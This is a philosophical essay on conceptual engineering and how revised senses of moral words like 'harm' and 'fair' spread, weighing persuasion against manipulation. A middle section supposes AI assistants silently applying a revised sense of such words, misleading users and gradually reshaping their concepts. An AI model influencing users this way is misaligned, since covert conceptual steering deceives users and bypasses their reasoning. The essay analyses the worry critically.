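# Rational Persuasion and Manipulation in Spreading Revised Moral Concepts

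## What it means to revise a moral concept and spread it

People sometimes conclude that a moral word ought to cover different cases than it does now. Campaigners for same-sex marriage, for instance, wanted "marriage" to apply to couples whom earlier speakers had left out. Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering, which means assessing concepts and trying to improve them rather than only describing them. It usually produces a revised sense, a meaning someone gives to an existing word that changes which cases the word covers. Other people then have to start using the revised sense, and how a reformer gets them to do so is a moral question of its own. A reformer can change how people use "harm" or "fair" with or without giving them reasons.

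### From diagnosis to use

Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, divide the field into assessing "representational devices" (words, concepts and whatever else people think and talk with), proposing improvements, and trying to put the improvements into effect. Others divide it differently, though the number of stages matters little. Isaac lists description, evaluation, design, test and implementation, while Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, lists design, evaluation and implementation.

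Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, takes up the example of "death" from the bioethics literature. A reformer would begin by describing what people use the word for, which includes deciding when doctors may stop treatment and when a family may start on the funeral and the inheritance. The reformer would then evaluate the old, rough concept and find that artificial respiration and organ transplants have left it too imprecise for those purposes. The next step is to redesign it, perhaps by proposing the permanent loss of all brain function as the criterion. The last is to implement the new concept by getting hospitals, courts and grieving relatives to say "dead" when, and only when, that criterion applies.

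Besides redesigning a defective concept, Cappelen and Plunkett allow for living with it, abandoning it, or replacing it for certain purposes. A reformer can also coin a new word, which Chalmers thinks is often the cleaner choice in theoretical work because nobody then confuses the new meaning with the old. But it is hard to get people to use a new word when they already use the old one.

In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2021) describe the "implementation challenge" as the problem of recruiting people into using a concept that would improve their repertoire. Success means uptake, that is, people adopting the revised concept in their own speech and thought. Chalmers considers this the hardest part of conceptual engineering. He has occasionally got other philosophers to use a technical term his way, but reports that such attempts fail much more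 often than they succeed.

Henne separates what she calls the practical implementation challenge from a more abstract puzzle about how a change in the way people use a word could ever amount to a change in what it means. The practical challenge raises the questions about persuasion and manipulation.

### Word, concept and belief

*Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023) opens with a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. If the philosopher wins people over, at least three different things might have changed.

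The public meaning of "war" is the meaning the word has in English, and any single speaker can get it wrong. Herman Cappelen, whose 2018 book set the terms of the current debate, thinks nobody has much control over this meaning. Experts, the word's history and long patterns of use all help to fix it, and no one can survey all of these, let alone control them.

A concept can also be something in a particular person's head. Several philosophers, borrowing from psychology, take it to be the body of information that the person retrieves automatically when sorting cases and drawing conclusions. A reader might start automatically classifying cyberattacks as "war" even though no dictionary has changed its definition.

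Or the reader might only have acquired a new belief. Someone who has always thought that mass killing by a foreign state is war may start calling a foreign state's attack on a power grid "an act of war" after learning that it killed two hundred people. Neither the meaning of the word nor the person's concept of war has changed.

If two people agree on everything that happened during the attack and still disagree about whether it was war, they probably differ over the concept. This test is rough because, if a concept is a body of information, it includes some of a person's beliefs, and the boundary between the concept and their other beliefs becomes a matter of degree. Cappelen and Plunkett accept that many projects in conceptual engineering may turn out not to be about concepts, depending on where theorists draw such boundaries.

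Reformers can mostly accept that changing how people use a word may not change what it refers to. Koch and colleagues recount a thought experiment of Jennifer Nado's in which a "God of Semantics" reveals that "marriage" refers only to partnerships between a man and a woman, and that changes in usage will never alter this. Nado guesses that campaigners would continue anyway, since they wanted people to classify same-sex couples together with different-sex couples. That seems right, and it is why uptake is a matter of how people speak and classify cases, whichever theory of meaning is true.

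The distinction still matters to the listener. Someone who hears "that harmed her" will normally take it as information about what happened to her. If the speaker has changed what "harm" covers without saying so, the listener may mistake a change of concept for a new fact.

### Two senses of "harm"

The narrower sense of "harm", which can be called the interest sense, comes from legal philosophy. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg works from what he calls the orthodox analysis, on which one person harms another by invading, or thwarting, one of the other's interests. People have an interest, or stake, in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Health and a sufficient income qualify, as do long-range aims such as raising a family or writing a book, but a momentary wish to go to the cinema doesn't. Even a strong desire may not be enough. Most football fans who haven't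 bet on the match have no real stake in it, however badly they want their team to win. So on this account people can be disappointed and frustrated without having been harmed.

The wide sense of harm includes distress and offence in their own right, whereas Feinberg distinguished them from harm. A passage of his quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) classes disgust, shocked sensibilities, embarrassment and anxiety as offence, among experiences that are unhappy "but not necessarily harmful".

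Suppose a passer-by sees a hit-and-run driver knock down a stranger and feels wretched for the rest of the day. In the interest sense, the driver harmed only the victim. Feinberg discusses just this kind of case and says that the onlooker's unhappiness leaves the onlooker's own interests largely unaffected. In the wide sense, the driver harmed the passer-by too. If the passer-by were the victim's mother, the driver would have harmed her in both senses, because a loving parent has a lasting stake in how her child fares. Distress severe enough to ruin someone's health is also a harm in both senses. The two senses differ over distress that leaves the rest of a person's life about as it was, and a great deal of distress is of this kind.

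What a principle permits can depend on which sense of a concept it uses. John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets society restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, asks about people who suffer just from knowing that others live or think in ways they consider immoral. If their suffering is harm, the principle offers at least some reason to interfere with the people who upset them. Waldron argues that analysing the concept of harm isn't enough to decide whether it is, and that we have to look at Mill's reasons for the principle. Mill valued the shattering of moral complacency, so on Waldron's reading he must have considered this kind of distress good.

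Only empirical evidence can show whether the interest sense of "harm" is the ordinary one and the wide sense the revision. Feinberg himself notes that an earthquake does enormous harm "in the ordinary sense" although, on his definition, only human beings can invade an interest. In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam wrote 66 short vignettes and ran three studies, with 350, 301 and 341 participants, to build a measure of how broadly a person applies four harm-related concepts: bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. The scale doesn't test the word "harm" itself, so it can't show where most English speakers draw the line. But people's differences on the related concepts make it likely that they also differ on "harm". If they do, a use of the word that is a revision for one listener may already be ordinary for another.

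### Two senses of "fair"

Numbers can illustrate the disagreement over "fair". A hypothetical bank has 100 loan applicants from group A, 60 of whom would repay, and 100 from group B, 30 of whom would repay. The bank uses a perfect predictor, which no real bank has, to approve exactly the applicants who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
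| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 100% | 100% |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 60% | 30% |

Two people who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about whether the bank's policy is fair, because they may mean different things by "fair". One may mean that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Computer scientists call this standard equal opportunity, and the policy meets it perfectly. The other may mean that both groups receive loans at the same rate, a standard known as demographic parity. The policy fails this standard badly, since members of group A get loans twice as often as members of the other group. The predictor makes no mistakes, so error does not explain the gap.

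The bank could satisfy both standards by also lending to 30 people in group B who won't repay. It would then approve 60 people in each group and still turn away nobody who would have repaid. But it would have 30 bad loans, and it would be lending to 30 of the 70 would-be defaulters in group B and to none of the 40 in group A, which some people would call unfair in yet another sense.

Each standard has a moral argument in its favor, and we can't choose between these arguments by arithmetic. Equal opportunity treats applicants alike when they are alike in the respect a lender cares about. Demographic parity looks better to someone who thinks that group B's low repayment figure results from past injustice and that a bank shouldn't pass that injustice on.

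### Why moral words are different

When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they changed what people could infer from calling something a fish, such as how it breathes and breeds, but the change didn't make anyone guilty of wrongdoing.

Thomasson's account of word meaning helps to show what is different about "harm". She thinks of a word as having rules for when to apply it and further rules for what follows once someone has applied it, and the second kind can include rules about how to treat people. Once a speaker has called something a harm, there is a case for blame or apology, perhaps for compensation, sometimes for a law. Calling an arrangement fair tends to excuse the people who run it. If a reformer changes when the word applies and leaves alone what follows from it, then the blame or the excuse moves to new cases, and nobody has had to argue that those cases deserve it. (Philosophers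 call a definition that exploits this a persuasive definition.)

Queloz and Bieber take one example from Victor Klemperer, who chronicled the language of Nazi Germany. Over twelve years, newspapers, broadcasts and school books increasingly reserved "heroism" for military bravery and death-defying action. The regime didn't need to define the word, which remained a term of praise but applied to fewer things. Afterwards, Klemperer met young people who sincerely wanted to repair their education but drifted back into Nazi ways of thinking whenever heroism came up. This is one observer's testimony about a state that also controlled the press and the schools, so it can't show how much effect the change in usage would have had without that control.

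The same mechanism can serve causes that many people support, since anyone who changes what an old moral word covers can use its force, for good or ill. Chalmers notes that a new term such as "civil union" can take over some of the roles of marriage for same-sex couples, but lacks the power, associations and legal roles that "marriage" already has. Attaching the revised concept to the old word was much more effective.

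### The assistant as a test case

Someone might try to spread a revised moral concept through rational persuasion, coercion, or manipulation. Rational persuasion offers reasons the other person can assess and reject. Coercion secures compliance by force or the threat of a penalty. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that wrongs the person influenced, though theories differ on why. These methods rarely occur in pure form. Queloz and Bieber observe that charisma helps even good arguments persuade, and that children learn arithmetic partly under compulsion.

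AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude are hard to fit into this scheme. An assistant might consistently use "harm" in the wide sense without saying so, which would be an undeclared revision for anyone who uses the interest sense. If a user asks whether a blunt review of a friend's novel would harm the friend, the assistant says yes. The user, who has the interest sense in mind, takes this as a prediction that the friend's career or health will suffer. Similarly, a bank employee might describe the lending policy above and ask whether it is fair. An assistant that always uses "fair" to mean demographic parity would simply say no. Nobody has threatened either user or given them a reason for using the word that way. Each may come away with a false belief, and hundreds of such answers might change their concept.

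The company that builds the assistant can't avoid the problem by taking no view on what "harm" means. Veluwenkamp and a co-author argue, about technology in general, that engineers who want to design for a value such as democracy or trust also need to settle how to conceptualise it. Likewise, an assistant that is supposed to avoid harm will rely on some sense of "harm" in its answers, whether or not anyone at the company chose it. Keeping to Feinberg's sense wouldn't be neutral either, since it would be a revision for a user who has always counted distress as harm.

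## Why Queloz and Bieber want concept change to depend on persuasion

Queloz and Bieber think a liberal democracy should want changing people's concepts to remain difficult, though writers on conceptual engineering mostly treat this difficulty as a regrettable limit on what reformers can do. They argue that a society could give somebody control over which concepts people use, but that this would expose the weak to abuse by the powerful and let the powerful manufacture the consent that is supposed to restrain them. Reformers should therefore have to persuade people. The paper appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, and doesn't discuss AI assistants, so working out how much of the argument applies to them takes some care.

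### Control over uptake is a political choice

The philosopher Mark Richard has compared a new concept to a new gene variant in a population, which may spread or die out. Queloz and Bieber point out that reformers can do more than release a concept and hope it spreads, because people can change the conditions under which variants compete. For example, factory soot darkened the trees in industrial areas, which made pale peppered moths easier for birds to spot, and dark moths became common. With concepts, people can also intervene more directly by setting up institutions that all but guarantee adoption.

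Medicine has such institutions. The World Health Organization publishes the International Classification of Diseases and revises it regularly, so that doctors, insurers, regulators and drug companies can change their terms together. Doctors have to learn the current terms to enter the profession and advance in it. Law also has central authorities in each jurisdiction on what legal terms mean, and legal training covers both the terms and the rules for revising them. Changes can therefore spread through both professions without each member having to be persuaded individually.

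Queloz and Bieber approve of these arrangements because it matters a great deal that doctors mean the same thing by a diagnosis. They conclude from the example that societies decide how much control over uptake to create. Even if Cappelen is right that nobody has much control over conceptual change now, a society could build institutions that gave someone control over which concepts people use.

Doing this for a moral word would be much harder, because nobody can exclude people from ordinary conversation the way a profession can exclude those who won't use its terms. To control the use of "fair" as closely, a state would probably have to run the schools and the press and punish people who kept to the old usage. Queloz and Bieber accept something close to this, since they say rulers with such power normally exist only in totalitarian states. Their premise is only that someone could establish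 such power. They picture the extreme case as a "Ministry of Conceptual Engineering", which could make people use any concept it chose in any area of life.

### The liberal argument

The case against such a ministry begins with Judith Shklar, a political theorist whose 1989 essay set out a "liberalism of fear". She started from the historical memory of cruelty, whereas many liberals start from natural rights or an ideal of personal development. She expected some agents of government to behave lawlessly and brutally most of the time unless something stopped them, and she wanted political institutions to prevent the worst before they aimed at the best. Queloz and Bieber turn this into a rule of thumb that an institution should have only as much power as one would risk seeing in the wrong hands.

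The power to improve people's concepts can also be used to make them worse. In Newspeak, the language George Orwell invented for *1984*, the word "equal" has lost its political sense, so "all men are equal" is a plainly false claim about people's size, weight or strength. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, sleeping children hear a recorded lesson about which castes are clever and which are stupid, 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months. Queloz and Bieber concede that Huxley's faith in conditioning was dated and exaggerated.

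Queloz and Bieber's historical case is Nazi Germany, where Klemperer recorded a narrowing of "heroism" that the regime brought about mainly by exposure rather than by decree. From cases like this, they conclude that the most effective ways of controlling uptake also tend to escape scrutiny. That may be true, but they don't compare hidden campaigns with open ones, and the campaign for same-sex marriage was very open.

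The argument applies even if the first people to hold the power use it well. They might improve everyone's concepts for a decade, then lose an election to people who might misuse it. The argument also extends beyond governments, because Shklar's basic distinction was between the weak and the powerful, and she left open who falls on which side. On this view, people may have most reason to fear a weak state that can't restrain powerful private actors.

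An obvious objection is that existing concepts may already oppress people. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, women had trouble explaining to others, and perhaps to themselves, what was happening to them at work. If a society makes concepts hard to change, it prolongs such harms, so people who fear oppression ought to want faster change.

Queloz and Bieber give two answers. The first is that the liberalism of fear is mainly concerned with abuses of power, and oppressive concepts are only one product of such abuse, "and hardly the worst". This is unlikely to persuade someone who suffers under an existing concept, because it mostly restates a priority they reject. The second, better answer is that a new power over concepts would probably go to people who are already powerful. They tend to benefit from existing concepts, so they would have every incentive to use the power to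 block reform. Even if they used it well, someone else could later use it for another purpose.

This second answer gives the victims of bad concepts a reason of their own to oppose the ministry. But it only works against powers that somebody can take over. If a few activists start using "harassment" in a broader sense among themselves and the habit spreads, they haven't created an office that an opponent could capture. A reformer who gets people to follow speakers they already trust doesn't need such an office either.

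### Why control over concepts can amount to control over beliefs

Imposing a concept might seem milder than imposing a belief. A government that teaches its citizens a particular concept of legitimacy hasn't told them that it is legitimate, so they can still examine its record and judge it illegitimate.

Queloz and Bieber answer with a point from the philosopher David Wiggins, that the features of a situation can leave a person "nothing else to think but that" a concept applies. Suppose a government that has kept order for twenty-five years gets its citizens to call any government legitimate if it has kept order for twenty. Citizens who check the facts honestly can then only conclude that their government is legitimate. The government chose the test because it already passed it. It never had to tell anyone what to believe, and the citizens will feel, with some justification, that they worked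 it out for themselves.

Queloz (2025) returns to this point in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* and says it applies especially to what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. "Treasonous" is an example. The facts largely settle whether an act was treasonous, and anyone who accepts that it was also accepts that there is something to condemn. Thin concepts such as "good" and "right" are much less closely tied to particular facts. Because a thick concept links facts to verdicts tightly, spreading one can be a "camouflaged" attempt to manipulate beliefs.

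In the lending example, someone who has come to use "fair" to mean demographic parity, and who sees the two approval rates, can only conclude that the policy is unfair. With the equal-opportunity sense, the same person would have to ask how many applicants in each group would have repaid, and would then find the policy fair. The wide sense of "harm" leaves less room for argument than the interest sense. A blunt review that upsets the novelist has harmed the novelist in the wide sense, but people can still disagree about whether it damaged anything in which the novelist has a lasting stake.

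Still, a concept constrains people this firmly only while they keep using it. The citizens in the example could ask why twenty years of order should make a government legitimate. Queloz borrows a case from Iris Murdoch in which a woman considers her daughter-in-law vulgar and undignified. She suspects that she is jealous, looks again, and finds the younger woman refreshingly simple and spontaneous. She was free to describe her daughter-in-law differently, but she needed a reason to try. People who don't know that someone has changed what a word covers have one less reason to try describing things differently.

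The book is also more cautious about how much influence anyone can get in this way, which Queloz calls "easily overstated". Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, advertised that he could engineer the public's consent, but this proved much harder than he had made it sound. Queloz thinks people should be similarly wary of large claims about digital technology, some of which come from people with an interest in exaggerating its power. His caution is compatible with the earlier paper, in which Queloz and Bieber ask whether anyone should have full control over concepts and don't claim that anyone is close to having it. But it makes it harder to argue from the dangers of the ministry to the dangers of some much weaker influence.

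### The democratic argument

A democracy needs the consent of the governed. People give or withhold consent by judging whether those in power use that power legitimately, and they judge with whatever concept of legitimacy they have. If the government controls the concept, it can ensure that they judge in its favor. Their consent then no longer limits the government's power, because the government used that power to produce it. Queloz and Bieber call this "the engineering of consent", Bernays's phrase, and hold that engineered consent isn't real consent.

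Someone might reply that citizens could vote on their concepts. Queloz and Bieber agree that concepts are a fit subject for politics, because people reasonably disagree about which goals a concept should serve. Even people who share a goal can disagree about which concept would serve it, because a concept's effects are hard to foresee. For example, nationalist and anti-Semitic movements, which Nietzsche abhorred, took up his idea of the *Übermensch*. The historian Samuel Moyn has criticised even the concept of human rights, arguing that it draws attention to whether people have enough and away from how unequal they are.

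An elected parliament could debate a revised concept of fairness, adopt it by majority vote and hand it to an agency that makes everyone use it. Queloz and Bieber accept that this decision could be democratic when parliament makes it. But by the next election, the agency has changed how voters understand their own interests and what they imagine a government could do. Voters choose the next parliament with this changed understanding, and that parliament gives the agency its next instructions. After a few rounds, voters are no longer an independent check on the people shaping their concepts. Queloz and Bieber conclude that a democracy has to spread the power over concepts across society.

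This seems convincing for an agency with nearly complete control over political concepts, but it is less clear what follows for weaker forms of control. Every government has some effect on its citizens' concepts through its laws and schools, and Queloz and Bieber don't think that this makes elections meaningless. They say that their argument gets weaker as control decreases, but they don't say how quickly.

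### How much persuasion the conclusion demands

Queloz and Bieber offer *pro tanto* reasons, which count for something but can be outweighed by other reasons. They think a society could sensibly make concepts slightly easier to change, even if this made it slightly less liberal and democratic. How far to go is, in their view, a political question that nobody can settle by theorizing alone. They recommend keeping conceptual engineering challenging "by making it require persuasion". People and institutions may claim the moral authority to tell others which concepts to use, so long as they lack the power to force anyone to comply.

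"Persuasion" here includes more than offering reasons that the listener can assess and reject. Queloz and Bieber think influence can be acceptable without being pure argument. They say that people would have no concepts left to think with if they gave up every concept that had spread partly through someone's power.

Schooling is their main example. Teachers pass on concepts that earlier mathematicians, historians and biologists designed, and pupils begin by using them uncritically. If all goes well, pupils later learn to question these concepts, which they can do only because they absorbed them first. Queloz and Bieber cite Bernard Williams's observation that some pupils listen only because somebody makes them, and that a good teacher replaces this compulsion with other powers of persuasion.

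Liberal democracies accept this for arithmetic but reject anything as heavy-handed for "justice" or "liberty". Queloz and Bieber attribute the difference partly to these societies' respect for people's freedom to understand political values differently from one another and from the state. But primary school teachers also teach children what is fair, often by making them share things, and "fair" is as contested as any word in politics. Respect for disagreement rules out a ministry, but it doesn't settle how much of this teaching is acceptable.

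Queloz and Bieber admit that drawing the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable persuasion "in any principled way and at a general level is notoriously hard". This leaves a gap in their argument. The demand for persuasion clearly excludes a ministry that punishes people for using the wrong concept, but until someone draws the distinction, it doesn't settle what to think about advertising, a slanted newspaper or a charismatic speaker.

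For bodies that have some control over uptake, Queloz and Bieber propose three checks. The body's power should be limited to a particular domain, it should ideally declare its revisions openly, and the people who run it should be accountable, for instance because members can vote them out. A medical association that redefined a disease could satisfy all three. Limiting its domain would also help keep it accountable, because people outside medicine could judge its conduct using concepts it had not shaped. How much declaring a revision helps the listener is partly an empirical question.

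Other writers would restrict reformers more. In *Plain Language Politics*, Flanigan and Davis (2022) argue that people shouldn't try to revise political concepts at all, even where no central body is involved. They object partly because those who favor a word's new sense can correct, shame or stigmatize people who use the old one. They recommend arguing for reform in words whose meaning people already share, which would avoid the misunderstandings that arise when someone revises a word's meaning without saying so. But campaigners for same-sex marriage would then have had to wait for other people to use "marriage" their way first, which seems too much to ask, whereas Queloz and Bieber would require them only to win people over.

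### A company that cannot enforce anything

A company that builds an AI assistant has a good deal of control over how the assistant uses "harm" but very little over how anyone else does. It can't fail its users in an exam or strike them off a register, and someone who keeps saying "she was upset, but it didn't harm her" loses nothing by it. The comparison with medicine and law therefore fails, and so does the part of the democratic argument that assumes nearly complete control. If Queloz and Bieber wanted only that nobody should have the power to enforce a concept, they would not object to the assistant.

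But Queloz and Bieber also want concept change to require persuasion, and an undeclared revision involves neither enforcement nor persuasion. Their conclusion contrasts enforcement with persuasion as if a reformer who couldn't force people would have to convince them. Klemperer's case shows that exposure to a new usage can partly take the place of persuasion. An assistant is only partly similar, since the Nazi regime silenced its rivals, while the assistant's user can still hear other people use "harm" in the old sense every day. How much this weaker exposure changes anyone's concepts is a question for psychology.

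One objection to undeclared revision applies however powerful the reformer is. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, discusses reformers who try to improve how others think by shaping their concepts. Some rely on assumptions about how people's minds work when they could have explained and argued. Kitsik calls this non-consultative. A consultative reformer would explain the aims and workings of the attempt and leave people free to refuse. Kitsik argues that people could reasonably feel that non-consultative reformers violate their sovereignty over their own beliefs, however kind the intention. This objection fits the assistant better than the fear of a ministry does, because it concerns how each user is treated and would apply even if there were only one. It fits less well if the assistant picked up the wide sense of "harm" from its training text and nobody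 at the company meant to teach it.

Shklar's premise carries over most easily of those in the 2021 paper. Queloz and Bieber name corporations among the private actors who might come to control concepts. A company can change what its assistant means by "fair" in a single update, and a later owner, or a government that pressures the company, could change it again. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a related case about advertising and social media algorithms, using the republican idea that people are unfree when they are subject to someone's arbitrary and unaccountable power. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could at any moment. On this view, a company that could revise its users' concepts at will would already dominate them, even if it never tried to. But this argument applies only if the company has that ability, and Queloz warns against accepting claims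 of this sort about digital technology too readily.

The democratic premise applies partly to "harm", a concept close to legitimacy but distinct from it. Queloz and Bieber count the harm principle among the few tools in liberal thought for separating good control over concepts from bad. If the wide sense of "harm" spread unannounced, it could loosen the limit that the harm principle places on power without any debate about the change.

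Companies may also have a stake in how particular words are defined. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, a firm that harvests your personal data hasn't reduced your freedom unless it interferes with what you do. Queloz notes that it has reduced your freedom if freedom means that nobody has arbitrary power over you, because you now depend on the firm not to use the data against you. If such a firm had an assistant that always used "freedom" in the first sense, the firm would resemble, on a small scale, the government that picks a test of legitimacy it already passes.

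An assistant would also do badly on the three checks. A general-purpose assistant isn't restricted to one domain, since it answers questions about both lending and a friend's novel. Its users can stop using it, but they can't vote out the people who decide how it uses words. An undeclared revision is by definition not transparent. But Queloz and Bieber might not demand all three checks of a company whose influence turned out to be slight, since they propose them for bodies that already have control.

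Queloz has since applied the liberalism of fear to AI himself, in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a paper on personalized AI advisors that would help users reason about their own values. It proposes that avoiding domination should take priority, that the public should be able to contest the norms such systems work with, and that some civic burdens should stay outside personalization. The demand for contestable norms is the most relevant to the case of "harm" and "fair", and it requires some disclosure, because the public can hardly contest a sense of "fair" that it doesn't know the system is using.

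Benjamin Lang, who proposed such advisors, has replied to Queloz. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026), he says that an advisor built to his design would take in information only from its user. Outsiders could steer it only through the commitments its makers had built in, such as a position on logic or on what counts as evidence. Lang defends many of these as things people must take for granted to have an intelligible conversation, and allows that some may still warrant disclosure. An ordinary assistant's sense of "harm" is also built in, but this defence doesn't cover it, because people can talk well with either sense of the word. A company that settles on one could have chosen differently.

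Queloz and Lang also disagree about authority. Queloz imagines an advisor telling a user who disowns some value that the user felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and worries that people will find this hard to resist. Lang answers that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, and compares it to hearing the same thing from thirty friends and relatives. This is a fair answer about what the user has felt or done. But past occasions can't show whether distress ought to count as harm, so a user who gives way on that point because the assistant remembers so much has done so without being given a reason.

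## Persuading people to adopt a concept, directly or through those they trust

An argument for changing a concept, such as a reformer's argument for the wide sense of "harm", has to be about what people can do with the concept. Concepts aren't true or false themselves, but people use them to say and think things that are, such as "the driver harmed the passer-by".

### What a reason to adopt a concept can be

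One good reason to adopt a concept is that it groups together cases people need to handle in the same way. Gibbons, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, gives the example of "disinformation", meaning information that is deliberately false or misleading. Stopping deliberate liars takes different methods from stopping people who pass on honest mistakes, so anyone trying to do either can use a concept that separates them. A concept may also lead people to draw the right conclusions. The law forbids torture, so someone who wants to protect prisoners has a reason to prefer a concept of torture that covers waterboarding. These reasons rest on factual claims about liars and interrogators, and evidence can count against those claims.

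Philosophers also recommend revised concepts for being more precise or more consistent than the old ones. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that outside fields such as logic this is rarely enough. He calls the question of why people should let a concept someone else designed guide their thoughts and actions "the authority problem". With a concept of harm, for example, the question is why anyone should sort acts by that concept at all, which is more basic than whether it matters, on some occasion, that an act was harmful.

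Queloz's example is the philosopher Michael Tooley's attempt to give "person" sharp boundaries for use in debates such as the one over abortion. If the sharper concept permits killing infants in situations where the vague one makes this abhorrent, someone horrified by that result won't accept it just because the concept is more precise. Similarly, Ronald Dworkin defined liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Bernard Williams objected that people who value liberty care mainly about not being in someone else's power, and that redefining the word doesn't change what they care about. If a just law leaves some of them less free, they have lost something, and a concept that hides this loss serves them badly.

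Queloz proposes that reformers start from what people already care about. They would argue that if using a concept satisfies one of a person's concerns better than doing without it, that person has a reason to use it, though other reasons may outweigh it. "Concern" here covers needs, interests, projects and aspirations, provided that people would still endorse them on reflection. A concern doesn't count if people would lose it as soon as they learned that someone had planted it by deception.

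The concern has to be one that people have now. A concept may have survived because it helped keep an oppressive regime stable, and people who know this have no reason to want it to keep having that effect. Some philosophers would still count that effect as the concept's function, because they identify a concept's function with the past effects that explain why it survived.

Usefulness may seem the wrong sort of reason for adopting a moral concept, since people who think about harm only because it benefits them seem to have missed the point of morality. Queloz replies that a concept can be useful precisely because its users don't think about its usefulness. The desire to avoid getting burnt gives people a reason to have the concept of fire, but once they have it they just notice the smoke and leave the building. In the same way, people might have a reason to use a concept that makes them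 care about others for the others' sake. The concern that gives them this reason can itself be moral, such as a concern for justice. This seems right, but Queloz also lets self-interest count, so a factory owner may have a real reason to prefer a narrow concept of harm, though it isn't a reason for the factory's neighbours to adopt that concept.

Queloz accepts this consequence. He holds that a concept has authority for particular people, given their particular concerns, and may have none for others. Two groups who disagree about which concept of liberty to use may both understand the matter well but want to use the word for different purposes.

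Before people can decide whether a concept deserves authority over them, they have to understand it without yet living by it. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Adrian Moore, in which an ethnographer knows exactly what counts as the Sabbath, and what it requires of those who observe it, without observing it. A listener who understood the wide sense of "harm" in this way could work out which new acts it would count as harmful and whom it would expose to blame, and then choose whether to adopt it. But listeners can make this choice only if they know that the word has two senses.

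### An argument for the wide sense of "harm"

Here is a short argument on Queloz's pattern, addressed to someone who uses the interest sense:

1. You want to notice when something you do makes another person's life worse.
2. Serious distress makes a person's life worse while it lasts, even if it leaves their health, income and long-range aims as they were.
3. You would overlook less of this distress if you counted it as harm.
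4. So you have some reason to count it as harm.

Most listeners would agree that they want to notice such things, but they may also want to use "harm" for another purpose. Mill's harm principle, for instance, requires a much narrower concept than one that includes distress at the neighbours' opinions.

The claim about distress can also be challenged. Mill, as Waldron reads him, thought it good for people to have their moral complacency shattered, and many people would say something similar about grief, which hurts but which they would still want to feel after a death. The reformer could reply that these are exceptions, or that the distress is bad in itself but worth it for other reasons. With either reply, the reformer concedes that calling something a harm will settle less than it used to.

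Whether people would overlook less distress if "harm" were widened is an empirical question. English already has "hurt", "upset" and "humiliated", and a listener may think these words are enough. The change could even backfire, because, as Gibbons points out, people who hear a widened word as exaggeration may start to discount claims they would otherwise have accepted from the speaker. One of his examples is the 2017 row over an article by the philosopher Rebecca Tuvel. Suzanna Danuta Walters called the idea that an article in a specialized feminist journal causes harm "a grave misuse of the term". Gibbons takes no side on whether widening "harm" is a good idea. He gives examples of lost credibility but doesn't measure the loss, so the danger is plausible but its size is unknown.

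Even a listener who accepts all three premises can say that other reasons outweigh the conclusion. They might, for instance, prefer to speak of "emotional harm" and keep the old meaning of "harm". Gibbons thinks that separate expressions usually cause less trouble than adding a competing sense to an existing word, and he cites "sexual harassment" as a distinct concept that improved on that of harassment alone. But reformers who want the old word's full force, as the campaigners for same-sex marriage did, will probably have to accept some confusion.

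Rational persuasion should work this way. The listener can see each step, say which one they reject, and reject it without penalty. If speaker and listener differ over what "harm" is for, they at least know that neither is merely confused, and Queloz thinks this makes it easier to disagree respectfully. He quotes Williams's remark that it isn't respectful to tell people who have lost out in a political decision to "wise up" and revise their definitions. Similarly, if rejected applicants in the lending example say that they have been treated unfairly, telling them that they don't understand the word "fair" would not answer their complaint, whichever sense of it the bank prefers.

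### Rorty's challenge

So far the reformer and the listener have agreed on what counts as a reason. Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist, argued that this agreement fails when a change is large enough. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989) he discusses changes between whole vocabularies, ways of speaking as broad as Galilean mechanics, Romantic poetry or socialist politics. People who share a vocabulary can distinguish well enough between being given a reason to change their mind, as in a Socratic dialogue, and merely being caused to change it, as by hypnosis. But a new vocabulary brings new standards for what counts as a good reason. It may look bad by the old standards and good by its own, and there are no neutral standards for deciding between them. Rorty concludes that the distinction between reasons and causes stops being useful when people move from one vocabulary to another.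 On his account, Europeans came to talk like Galileo or the Romantics by gradually losing the habit of using some words and acquiring the habit of using others, rather than by weighing the arguments and deciding to.

Rorty thought that philosophers who want such a change should redescribe many things in the new terms until younger people are tempted to talk the same way. If moral concepts always change like this, then arguing for a revised sense of "harm" isn't so different from using it until others follow, and Queloz and Bieber are demanding something nobody can provide. Rorty would have been sorry to draw this conclusion, since he wanted liberal societies to change by persuasion and not by force, but he also thought the two couldn't be neatly separated.

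*Conceptual Change and Future Paths for Pragmatism* raises the underlying puzzle for pragmatists in general, not only Rorty: if people can think only in the language they have, in what sense can they ever have reasons to change it? The usual answer is that people "reweave" the language from within, but the paper argues that this tells us too little.

It is more informative when the change is small. The argument for the wide sense of "harm" mentions the word, but its premises are about distress, lives going better or worse, and what people fail to notice. Someone who uses the interest sense already has all these concepts and cares about some of the things they pick out. The two parties can therefore argue about "harm" in words whose meaning neither wants to change. Most proposals for revising a moral concept are like this. Campaigners for same-sex marriage could appeal to love, commitment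 and equal treatment, which their opponents also valued, without first replacing anyone's whole way of speaking.

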